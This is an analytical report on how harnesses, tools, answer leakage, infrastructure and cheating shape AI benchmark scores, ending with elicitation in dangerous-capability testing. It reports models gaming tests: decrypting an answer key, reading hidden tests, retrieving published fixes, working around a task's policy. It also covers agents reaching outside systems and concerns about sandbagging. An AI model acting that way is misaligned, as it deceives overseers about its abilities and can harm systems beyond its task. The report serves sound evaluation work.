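The Duke harness also contained less strategy than "hand-built" might suggest. It let the model run Python code to search its own past moves, an idea the same team later developed into PRO-LONG.

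### OpenAI keeps the model's reasoning

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private set. This work inspired OpenAI to examine attempts by its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had beaten commercial video games but struggled with these puzzles. In July 2026, OpenAI attributed much of the model's confusion to two features of the official harness.

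The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI changed both behaviours with two API settings, neither of which gives the model a tool. One retains reasoning between moves, and the other summarises old context instead of deleting it.

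On the public set, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. According to OpenAI, the model thought for less time before each move because it no longer had to reinterpret the whole game, and it followed more consistent strategies. ARC Prize's score for GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8%, comes from the semi-private set and is not the baseline for this gain.

The experiment gives good evidence that the official harness greatly understated what this model could do with ordinary settings. OpenAI doesn't report how many runs it made, but a 25-point difference is probably too large to be due to chance. The experiment also weakens the claim in *ARC-AGI-3* that the API format does not limit performance. A model could succeed through the original interface when given a strategy, but without one, its performance depended heavily on how its reasoning was handled.

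OpenAI published only the combined effect of the two settings, so readers can't tell which one helped more. It also tested only its own model, which it had trained to work with its earlier reasoning in view. Discarding that reasoning may therefore have hurt this model more than it would hurt a rival's. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the result, but anyone with API access can test the same settings on the same public games.

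### Which settings Chollet accepts

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, in response, rejected harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose API settings if they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every API customer could use them. He admitted that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported."

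The foundation made a real concession, but it didn't reverse its position. It had originally objected to special preparation for its games, and a feature that also summarises long conversations in ChatGPT isn't special preparation. This distinction will be harder to apply if companies start tuning general features on puzzle games, because outsiders can't see what a feature was tuned on.

The Decoder also describes a disagreement over whether the official test used an older OpenAI API that lacked features Anthropic's API already had. If it did, the two companies' models ran under different conditions despite sharing a harness and a prompt. The article's headline comparison is between GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% and the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. These scores don't show which model is better, because the first is from the public set in OpenAI's harness and the second is from the semi-private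 set in ARC Prize's harness.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026, the foundation ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private set in two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, in which the model carries forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own context-management features, which for Astra preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and summarise long conversations. The table gives ARC Prize's published results, with the differences added.

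| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

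The gap between the best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, comes from context management rather than added tools, since Astra had no code interpreter or search engine in either condition.

Reasoning effort greatly affected scores in the Standard harness but hardly changed them in the Provider Adapter, partly because they were already close to 100% there. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. If that setting switches off hidden reasoning, there was little reasoning to preserve, and most of the benefit at that level must have come from how the harness handled the rest of the conversation. Testing the two features separately would be useful.

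Some of the pattern could be chance, since the foundation makes a single run per condition. For example, Astra did worse with low effort than with none in the Standard harness, but that might not happen again in another run. The difference between the harnesses is much less likely to be chance, because it appears at all six effort levels and is at least 35.9 points at each.

The Provider Adapter, which let Astra remember more, also cost less than the Standard harness at every level of effort. Counting only games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.66 times faster. Even the cheapest run cost about $315 per game, while each attempt by a human tester cost the foundation about $12.78 before bonuses.

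ARC Prize argues that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models when each has to decide for itself what to write down. The Provider Adapter tests how well a model plays with the memory features its developer designed for it. Astra was good at deciding what to write down under the Standard harness. Its notes in one game included the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a shorthand it had invented for changing the lengths of coloured mechanisms.

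Both are reasonable tests. The Provider Adapter seems closer to human testing in one respect, because people also remember their reasoning from one action to the next. But an exact record of earlier reasoning is better than human memory, and the human testers had no scratch pad. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. This is strong evidence that it could learn these games efficiently, but not that it would do so in the Standard harness, where its best score was still far from 100%.

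The Standard harness is the safer choice for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. The improvement is still very large, and most of it must come from the model, since the games and harness were the same.

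Some of OpenAI's launch publicity treated the 99.9% score as a sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and had warned at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, which real work often lacks.

### The run with tools

The foundation separately tested Astra with tools in the PRO-LONG harness, which let it write and run code in a sandbox. Astra wrote different programs for each game, including ones to read the board, model the rules and search for a route. In the maze game, it started with a program for navigation, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

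The human testers had no code interpreter, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. This is right for a comparison with people, because the scoring formula doesn't count moves made in a simulator. There is less reason to discount the tools when the question is what Astra can achieve as a working agent. Chollet's test for acceptable settings would probably permit a general code interpreter, so the argument for excluding one is that the model should work under the same conditions as the human testers.

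Fox and colleagues' PRO-LONG harness uses a simple form of memory. It writes every board, action and outcome to a log file without summarising them, and the agent searches the file with text commands or Python. The log can exceed 300,000 lines, but the model reads only the parts it retrieves. The harness has a prompt of about 30 lines and no separate agents for planning or checking.

Their experiments with GPT-5.5 on the public set help separate the effects of memory from those of tools, which the Astra results can't do. Every condition allowed at most 500 actions per game. In the first row below, the agent had the full set of coding tools and could write its own notes, but the harness didn't keep a log for it.

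| Log | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Full coding tools | 24.0% |
| Complete | File reading only | 23.1% |
| Complete | Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Complete | Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| Complete | Full coding tools, including writing and editing files | 41.2% |

Adding the log raised the score of an agent with full tools by 17.2 points, and adding full tools raised the score of an agent that could only read its log by 18.1 points. With either one alone, the score was about 24% or less. Code seems to help most when the agent has a complete record, and a long record is hard to use without code. A designer who changes both at once can't neatly divide the gain between them. The two full-tool scores are averages over several runs, with 95% intervals of about ±2 points without the log and ±3.5 with it, so the smaller steps in the table are less certain than the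 larger ones.

The agent's extra notes mattered little when it had the log. When the researchers deleted all files except the log after every call, the score fell only from 41.2% to 40.7%. Without the log, deleting the other files lowered the score by about four points.

Code can save actions, as in one game where the player controls two blocks that move together through a maze. With the log, GPT-5.5 wrote a model of the movement rules and searched it for valid routes, some more than 50 actions long. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. On games where the current board shows most of what matters, GPT-5.5 did similarly well with and without the log.

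PRO-LONG scored 94.6% in one run of the public set with a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and a limit of 2,000 actions per game. Taking the better result for games that the team ran twice raised this to 97.4%. To average 97.4% over 25 games, Fable 5 must have scored at least about a third of the points on BP35, where Opus 4.6 had scored zero with the team's earlier harness. The earlier failure therefore doesn't show that this kind of harness can't work on BP35. The model, the harness and the action limit had all changed, so any of them could explain the improvement.

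Scores also depend on whether a team reports an average or a best result. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% over five runs with PRO-LONG, but counting only its best run on each game gives 60.1%. A reader who compares one team's average with another's best could easily mistake the difference for an effect of tools.

### Results from outside harnesses

The foundation lists other researchers' results on a separate community leaderboard. Most of these results are self-reported, and all the ARC-AGI-3 entries use the public set. This selection comes from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* in November 2026.

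| Harness | Main idea | Public-set score | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tycho | Builds and tests a program that models the game | 100.0% | $2,986 |
| Retrodict | Checks proposed rules against every recorded frame | 99.9% | $654 |
| baseline1 | Builds a Python model of the game and plans with it | 99.0% | $400 |
| NOOA | Writes reusable code and keeps notes | 85.1% | $332 |
| DreamTeam | Divides the work among six agents | 38.1% | $18,000 |
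| OpenClaw | General harness with memory and code execution | 5.2% | $2,912 |

OpenClaw scored only 5.2% when the foundation itself ran it with both memory and code, so having both doesn't guarantee a good result. The list doesn't give the model for every entry, however, so the scores can't rank the harnesses. For example, Fox and colleagues rescored a released run of baseline1 with GPT-5.5, counting at most 500 actions per game, and got 45.1%. Baseline1's 99.0% on the leaderboard probably reflects a newer model, a larger budget or later changes to the harness.

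*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an early version of baseline1. The agent writes a Python program that predicts how the game will respond, checks it against earlier observations and simplifies it where possible. The prompts and code contain nothing specific to any game, and every attempt starts with an empty workspace. This is very different from replaying a stored solution, but the designer still chose a method that suits games with fixed rules, so the score partly reflects that choice.

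Outsiders can also have trouble reproducing the scores companies report. *Prime Agent* (2026) reports public-set runs in Claude Code and Codex that scored below the figures Anthropic and OpenAI had published. The paper uses the companies' figures for reference instead of its own, and it doesn't establish why the scores differ. Harness settings or variation between runs could explain the difference.

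The foundation does reward harness design in its competition, which has separate rules. In a post about the first milestone prize, ARC Prize (2026) describes the winning entry as a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, much like the Duke harness.

### The present rules

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, as it stood in November 2026, allows both harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 and requires a clear label for each result. By default, the foundation enables no tools, including code execution, and it must list any tool it does allow in the model's published settings. It rules out web search because a model's queries could reveal hidden games to outsiders.

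Reporting both conditions is a good solution to the dispute with OpenAI. It keeps a common test for comparing models and adds one closer to how developers use them.

The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that it shows only systems that cost less. All twelve Astra runs cost more than $10,000. The policy doesn't mention an exception, so the foundation should explain how it applies the cap. A spending limit would affect the Standard harness more, since it was the more expensive one for Astra at every effort level.

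The foundation's statements also conflict on which set of games is easier. *ARC-AGI-3*, dated April 2026, calls the public set "materially easier" than the private one. In its later policy, the foundation says that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones and that it expects higher scores on the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games in the official harness, which supports the April report. However, this is only one model with a low score, and the order could be different for stronger models if a few of the public games are exceptionally hard.

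The foundation watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs that hidden games have leaked, and it accepts an outside result only if the two scores are within 15 points of each other. Both checks depend on knowing how the sets compare in difficulty. Until the foundation publishes results for several models on both sets in the same harness, a score on one set is not a sound basis for estimating the score on the other.

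### Scores since September

ARC Prize's *Results* lists later scores of 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 (November 2026), 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It gives one score per model and does not specify the harness. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches Astra's result in the Provider Adapter, so the list probably shows each model's score in its better condition. If so, a gap of one or two points between companies could easily come from differences in how they manage context.

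The benchmark can no longer separate the leading models in that condition, but it still separates others. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44% in September and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05%. In November, Thinking Machines' smaller Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%, although it scored 96.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, which only requires a model to work out a pattern from a few examples.

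## Leaked answers, changing websites and cheating in tests with tools

Most benchmarks have public questions and answers, so an agent with a search engine may find the answers during the test. ARC-AGI-3 is an exception, since most of its games are hidden. Tools also make the result depend on websites and machines that change between runs, and they can let an agent get marked correct without doing the task. Testers can reduce all of these problems, but doing so usually makes the test less like ordinary use.

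### Answers that a search can find

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Tongyi Deep Research, an open research agent from Alibaba, was working on a medical question and opened a page on the homework site Chegg that contained the same question and its answer. The agent then abandoned its own reasoning and gave the answer on the page.

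To measure how often answers leak, the researchers ran Tongyi on six sets of medical questions and looked for three degrees of leakage. In the mildest, the search results include a site that probably hosts the benchmark, such as a dataset repository. In the next, the agent opens a page that contains the question or its source passage but not the answer. In the most serious, the page also contains the answer. A second model judged whether each page gave away the answer. People checked its judgments on one benchmark and found that every leak it had reported was real, but it had missed about one in six leaks.

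The table shows how often Tongyi found the answer, from adding up the published subgroups, and its scores with search off and on.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 89.0% | 91.3% |
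| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 28.4% | 40.6% |

Wang and colleagues report that leakage raised scores by up to 4 percentage points. This figure matches a gap on the Humanity's Last Exam subset, where Tongyi scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on the questions where no suspicious site appeared. The gap is weak evidence that leakage had so large an effect, because Tongyi found the answers to only three of the 149 questions. Those three can explain at most 2 points, and the rest could easily be chance.

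The MedMCQA result is firmer, because leakage probably explains less than half of the gain from search. Search added almost 15 points to Tongyi's score. Tongyi got 95% of the leaked questions right. Its score would have been about 2.5 points lower if it had done only as well on those questions as on the others, and about 5.5 points lower if it had only matched its accuracy without search on them.

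A high leak rate doesn't always mean an inflated score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. Valyu, another commercial agent, found no leaked answers on the same 100 questions, perhaps because it searches curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. But Valyu's leak rate was 78% on a benchmark whose questions come from PubMed articles. Restricting an agent's search to certain sources therefore prevents leaks only if the benchmark's questions weren't drawn from those sources.

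### Blocklists and transcript review

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes three safeguards for the tool-enabled run on Humanity's Last Exam. A blocklist blocked the search and page-reading tools from accessing certain web addresses. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read every transcript (the full record of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results) and flagged those in which the agent seemed to have found answers on pages about the exam. People then checked the flagged transcripts and marked the answer wrong in confirmed cases. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, Anthropic used the same approach for Claude Mythos Preview.

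These safeguards miss some cases. BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark, has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records that the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp and decrypted the answers. pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a summary of Anthropic's account, reports that the most effective measure Anthropic tried was blocking all search results containing any variation of the name "BrowseComp". It also reports that some commercial sites turned agents' search queries into permanent web addresses, so one agent's search could leave clues for the next.

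Opus 4.6 first scored 86.81% on BrowseComp with several copies of the model working together, or 1,099 correct answers out of 1,266. Anthropic later flagged 11 of the correct answers, blocked the leaks and reran those questions. Opus 4.6 got 8 of them right, which lowered its total to 1,099 − 11 + 8 = 1,096, or 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have given 1,088 out of 1,266, or 85.94%, and leaving them out would have given 1,088 out of 1,255, or 86.69%.

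The choice of method hardly matters when so few answers are flagged. It matters much more in software tests, where the published fix for a bug may be online or in the project's history. Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful solutions. The next table shows the same methods applied to three benchmarks. The calculation for SWE-bench Pro assumes that the 63% comes from the run that scored 87.1%.

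| Treatment of flagged answers | BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 | MedMCQA, Tongyi | SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as they are | 86.8% | 87.3% | 87.1% |
| Questions left out | 86.7% | 84.7% | 71% |
| Marked wrong | 85.9% | 64.1% | 32% |
| Test run again with leaks blocked | 86.6% | – | 73.0% |

Marking flagged answers wrong takes little work and removes any reward for finding leaked answers, but it assumes that the agent couldn't have solved those questions itself. That assumption is badly wrong on SWE-bench Pro, where Opus 4.8 solved 87.1% of the tasks at first and still solved 73.0% after Cursor sealed the project histories and restricted internet access. Even this drop may overstate the effect of leakage, because the restrictions could also have kept the agent from ordinary documentation. When many answers are flagged, the best remedy is to run the test again. Leaving out the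 flagged questions gave a similar result in both cases where the two methods can be compared, but it fails if the leaked questions are unusually hard or easy.

Blocking websites also makes a test less realistic. Anthropic's published blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam covers some individual papers and forum posts, but it also excludes whole sites, including Hugging Face, where developers share models, datasets and documentation, and the study sites Course Hero and Studocu. Blocking a whole site catches copies of the answers that blocking single pages would miss, including copies posted there later, but it removes more legitimate material. That loss is probably small for an academic exam, but it would be large in a test of machine-learning engineering, where a human engineer would use Hugging Face all the time. A tester can estimate the loss by running the agent with and without the blocklist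 on new questions that have no published answers.

### Live search and fixed collections

On the live web, pages change and disappear, and search engines change their rankings, so two runs of the same agent a month apart are not quite the same test. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, add that when each agent uses its own search engine, nobody can tell whether a better score comes from the model or the search engine. They built a version of BrowseComp in which every agent searches the same stored collection of 100,195 web documents.

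The original benchmark has only questions and answers, so the team had to find the evidence. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it look for supporting pages. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking that the pages supported every clue. To make the search harder, the team added about 76 pages per question that looked relevant but didn't help.

The fixed collection made it possible to change only the search tool. With BM25, an older method that matches words, GPT-5 scored 55.9%. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts, it scored 70.1% and made slightly fewer searches. The same change raised Claude Opus 4's score from 15.5% to 36.1%. In a test on the live web, a reader could easily have credited such gains to the model.

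However, BrowseComp-Plus keeps only 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. The team dropped most of the others because o3 or the students couldn't assemble complete evidence, so the remaining questions may be easier to research. Finding a page among 100,000 is also much easier than finding it on the web. A BrowseComp-Plus score therefore can't substitute for a BrowseComp score.

Even when the set of documents stays the same, scores can depend on how the answers are marked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that GPT-5's score rose from 70.1% to 72.9% when Anthropic marked the same transcripts with a different grading prompt. The original search tool returned only the beginning of each document, unlike the tools that customers use, so Anthropic also ran a version in which agents could open whole documents.

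Larger collections can recover some of the realism. *CORE* (2026) uses about 6.1 million Wikipedia articles for one set of questions and, for BrowseComp-Plus, 553 million web documents that other researchers collected independently of the benchmark. An agent then has to find the evidence among a lot of unrelated text, and another team can repeat the test. Testers would still need to check such a collection for copies of the questions. Any stored collection also goes out of date. The Wikipedia copy is from November 2023, so it can be used to compare search skill but not to test how well an agent follows current events.

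### Machine resources and chance

Agents that write and run programs also depend on the computer they use. Testers usually run each task in a container, a sealed environment with a set share of the machine's memory and processing power. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings with the same model and harness. The strictest setting stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest had no limit.

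The share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% at the strictest setting to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources, but the score barely changed. Most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. With more resources than that, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the agent must have been solving some tasks it couldn't solve before. It could now install large software packages or run programs that needed a lot of memory. From the strictest setting to the loosest, the score rose by 6 points.

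Tight limits therefore favour agents that write programs that use few resources, while loose limits favour agents that make good use of powerful machines. Either is reasonable to measure, but the designer needs to decide which. Anthropic recommends stating both the guaranteed resources and the higher limit at which the container is stopped, and setting them so that agents score about the same at each. Limits affect scores less on less demanding tasks. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory added only 1.5 points.

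Technical problems can also change which tasks count. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. The missing 23 are 4.6% of the test, so omitting them could change a score by more than the gap between two leading models.

Some variation remains even when the machines are the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Anthropic advises distrusting leads of less than 3 points unless the test set-ups are known and match. This seems sensible, but it may not be cautious enough for a single run. Repeating the test on several days reduces the effect of both chance and busy servers.

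### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

Anthropic distinguishes an agent's transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. Marking the outcome catches this false claim but doesn't show how the agent reached a correct outcome. An agent that can read files and run code may find the expected answer or exploit a fault in the marking program.

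METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using strategies the task forbids. In June 2026, METR's measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how it counted cheating. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. In some attempts, the model obtained information about hidden tests or hidden source code that specified the expected answer.

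The measure was METR's time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
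| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | – |

An invented example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose an agent solves eight of ten 8-hour tasks honestly. On ten 16-hour tasks, it solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate falls from 80% to 30%, crossing 50% at about 12 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% at both lengths, so any estimate of where it falls to 50% has to come from extending the curve beyond the longest task. If the tester leaves out the five cheating attempts, the agent has solved three of the remaining five 16-hour tasks, or 60%, but with only five tasks the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

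METR considers none of its three figures a robust measure of the model's ability. The first counts every task on which the model cheated as a failure, though the model might have solved some of them honestly. It could also be too high, because cheating that METR didn't detect counted as success. The second lacks data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model, which is why its interval is so wide. The third counts exploiting a fault as completing the task, and is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

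Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it. That judgement is plausible, but less independent than a successful measurement would have been.

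Of the three rules, counting cheating as failure is best for someone who wants to know how much work the agent will do as instructed. To estimate the most the model could do, the tester should instead repair the faulty tasks and run them again. This is slow for tasks that would take a person days, and the agent may find another fault.

The rules of a task also affect what counts as cheating. The benchmark τ²-bench includes a simulated airline whose policy forbids changes to the cheapest tickets. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes helped a customer by cancelling the booking and making a new one, or by upgrading the ticket first and then changing the flight. The benchmark counted a refusal as the correct response, so these solutions lowered the model's score. When Anthropic stated that the policy was meant to prevent any route to a change, the model stopped looking for one. METR likewise believes that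 the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Testers should state which methods are forbidden, keep the marking material where the agent can't reach it, and read a sample of successful transcripts as well as failed ones.

### Isolation and realism

In 2026, agents under evaluation reached real computer systems outside their tests, and developers paused some testing. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites the report of METR's investigation into one such incident, which involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. Containment is therefore part of the design and cost of a tool-enabled test. The designer has to decide what the agent can reach, check those limits before the first run and arrange for someone to watch the agent and stop it if necessary.

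The simplest protection is to cut the agent off from outside networks. This stops it from finding leaked answers through search, keeps the sources the same and greatly reduces the risk to other people's systems. But it also excludes much of what agents do at work, such as reading current documentation and using online services. Wang and colleagues argue that all agents should search the same isolated collection. This is a good way to compare models, but it doesn't suit every test. Checking whether a research product can find this week's regulations, for example, requires letting it search the live web.

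Partial isolation is often enough. For coding, the tester can store the packages and documentation the agent needs on a local server, and for web tasks they can use copies of websites. The copies leave out adverts, login problems and unexpected changes to a page, so agents may do better on them than on the real sites. A tester can run the main comparison in isolation and then try a small set of new, private tasks on the live web, with the agent limited to reading pages. If the scores differ, the transcripts may show whether the cause is missing sources, websites that are hard to use or easier tasks. Testers should supervise the live run more strictly and report its date with the score.

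Hiding the grading files and any later fixes in the project's history makes a test more realistic as well as more secure, because a programmer repairing a new fault wouldn't have them either. But a programmer would use general documentation, so blocking it makes the test less realistic.

### What a tool-free test avoids

A tool-free test avoids most of these problems, though random variation and marking errors remain. The model can't search for the answers, read the marking files or affect outside systems, and the state of the web can't change its score. An attempt can't end because a container runs out of memory, since the model runs no programs.

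Some benchmark answers also remain in training data despite filtering. Anthropic used three filters to keep benchmark material out of Opus 4.5's training data. They removed documents with several exact question-and-answer pairs, documents that shared long stretches of text with a benchmark, and documents containing special marker strings that benchmark designers add so that developers can exclude them. Rephrased questions from the AIME contest still got through, as did official solutions and answers written by other models.

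One AIME problem asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a probability written in lowest terms. Opus 4.5 made a small mistake and reached 27,903/32,768, whose numerator and denominator add up to 60,671. It then wrote that they add up to 237, the correct answer to the problem. Nothing in its written working leads to 237, so Anthropic suspects that the model had memorised it.

The same published pages can leak answers in tests with and without tools. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a web search for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For 13.8% of them, the results contained both a large part of the question and the correct answer. This doesn't prove that any particular model trained on those pages, but a developer that collects text from the web could easily have included them in its training data.

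Memorised answers can also hide leakage through search. If a model can already answer a question from training, finding the answer online doesn't change its score. This may partly explain why Gemini Deep Research gained only 2 points from search on MedQA, although it found the answers to 60 of the 100 questions. So a small difference between scores with and without tools isn't evidence that a benchmark is free of leaked answers. Private questions written after the model's training ended protect against both kinds of leak, if the tester also keeps the agent's search queries from revealing them.

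## Testing for dangerous capabilities: how much help to give the model

Most of the precautions described so far protect against a score that is too high. In a safety test, an inflated score causes a false alarm, which costs money and delays a release. A score that is too low can do more harm, because the developer may release the model without adequate safeguards.

This second error seems to be common. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), most evaluations of AI risk tend to underestimate the worst case. Elicitation is therefore important. This is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, harness design or extra computation.

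### What a negative result has to assume

Let m be the score that the tester measures and t the score at which the ability would become dangerous. Let g be the elicitation gap, here the further gain that the most capable relevant user could get from the same model while it is in use. The model is safe in this respect only if:

m + g < t

If the model's measured score is already above the danger threshold, it doesn't matter how much further added tools could raise it. If the score is below the threshold, the tester also has to show that added tools would raise it too little to reach the threshold, and the test doesn't measure that gain. The gain is large and hard to estimate when a model scores very low without tools, because the tester hasn't tried any of the tools that a user might add. Even a wide gap between the score and the threshold may therefore not be enough.

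To put a limit on g, the tester has to assume that no relevant user will have a useful tool that was missing from the test. The tester also has to assume that no relevant user will get better results through more effort, such as better prompts, a better harness, more attempts or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). The model must have tried to succeed, without refusing or deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). Finally, the result has to remain true as methods improve. People may keep improving the software around a released model for years while its weights stay the same, and a developer that has published the weights can't take them back.

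METR's late 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, shows which of these assumptions a tester can check. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget yet, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It tried two other harnesses, and both seemed to do worse than its own. After METR reviewed failed attempts and excluded seven faulty tasks, the model's time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR found no evidence of sandbagging in the model's written reasoning.

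METR had to take other assumptions on trust, such as OpenAI's unverified assurance that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the published account. Many outside testers know even less. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. A tester who can't remove a model's refusals or fine-tune it has weaker grounds than the developer would for concluding that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

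Readers can't judge any of this if the tester publishes only a score. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that, without an account of the elicitation, a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about one test configuration.

### What official and company documents require

The most detailed public rules on elicitation are in the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. The Code gives developers a voluntary way to comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

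Companies that sign the Code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, which its glossary defines as going beyond best practice. These methods must match both the elicitation abilities of the misusers in the risk scenario and the model's expected use, including the harness and tools in products that the company is planning or considering. Matching expected use is important for risks that involve no malicious user. If a company plans to run a model for days in an elaborate harness, a test for loss of human control should use an equivalent setup, even if no criminal could build it.

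The Code also describes at least 20 business days for testing as appropriate for most risks and methods. Testers must have enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and enough engineering support to find bugs or refusals that artificially lower the scores. The company has to tell the EU's AI Office how it elicited the model's capabilities and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

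Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), evaluations should approximate everything that the adversary in the company's threat model (its account of who might cause harm and how) could get from the AI model. Testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available harnesses. They may also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. OpenAI still treats a single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". One of its thresholds for critical cyber ability refers to a "tool-augmented model", so a test without tools cannot show that a model falls below it.

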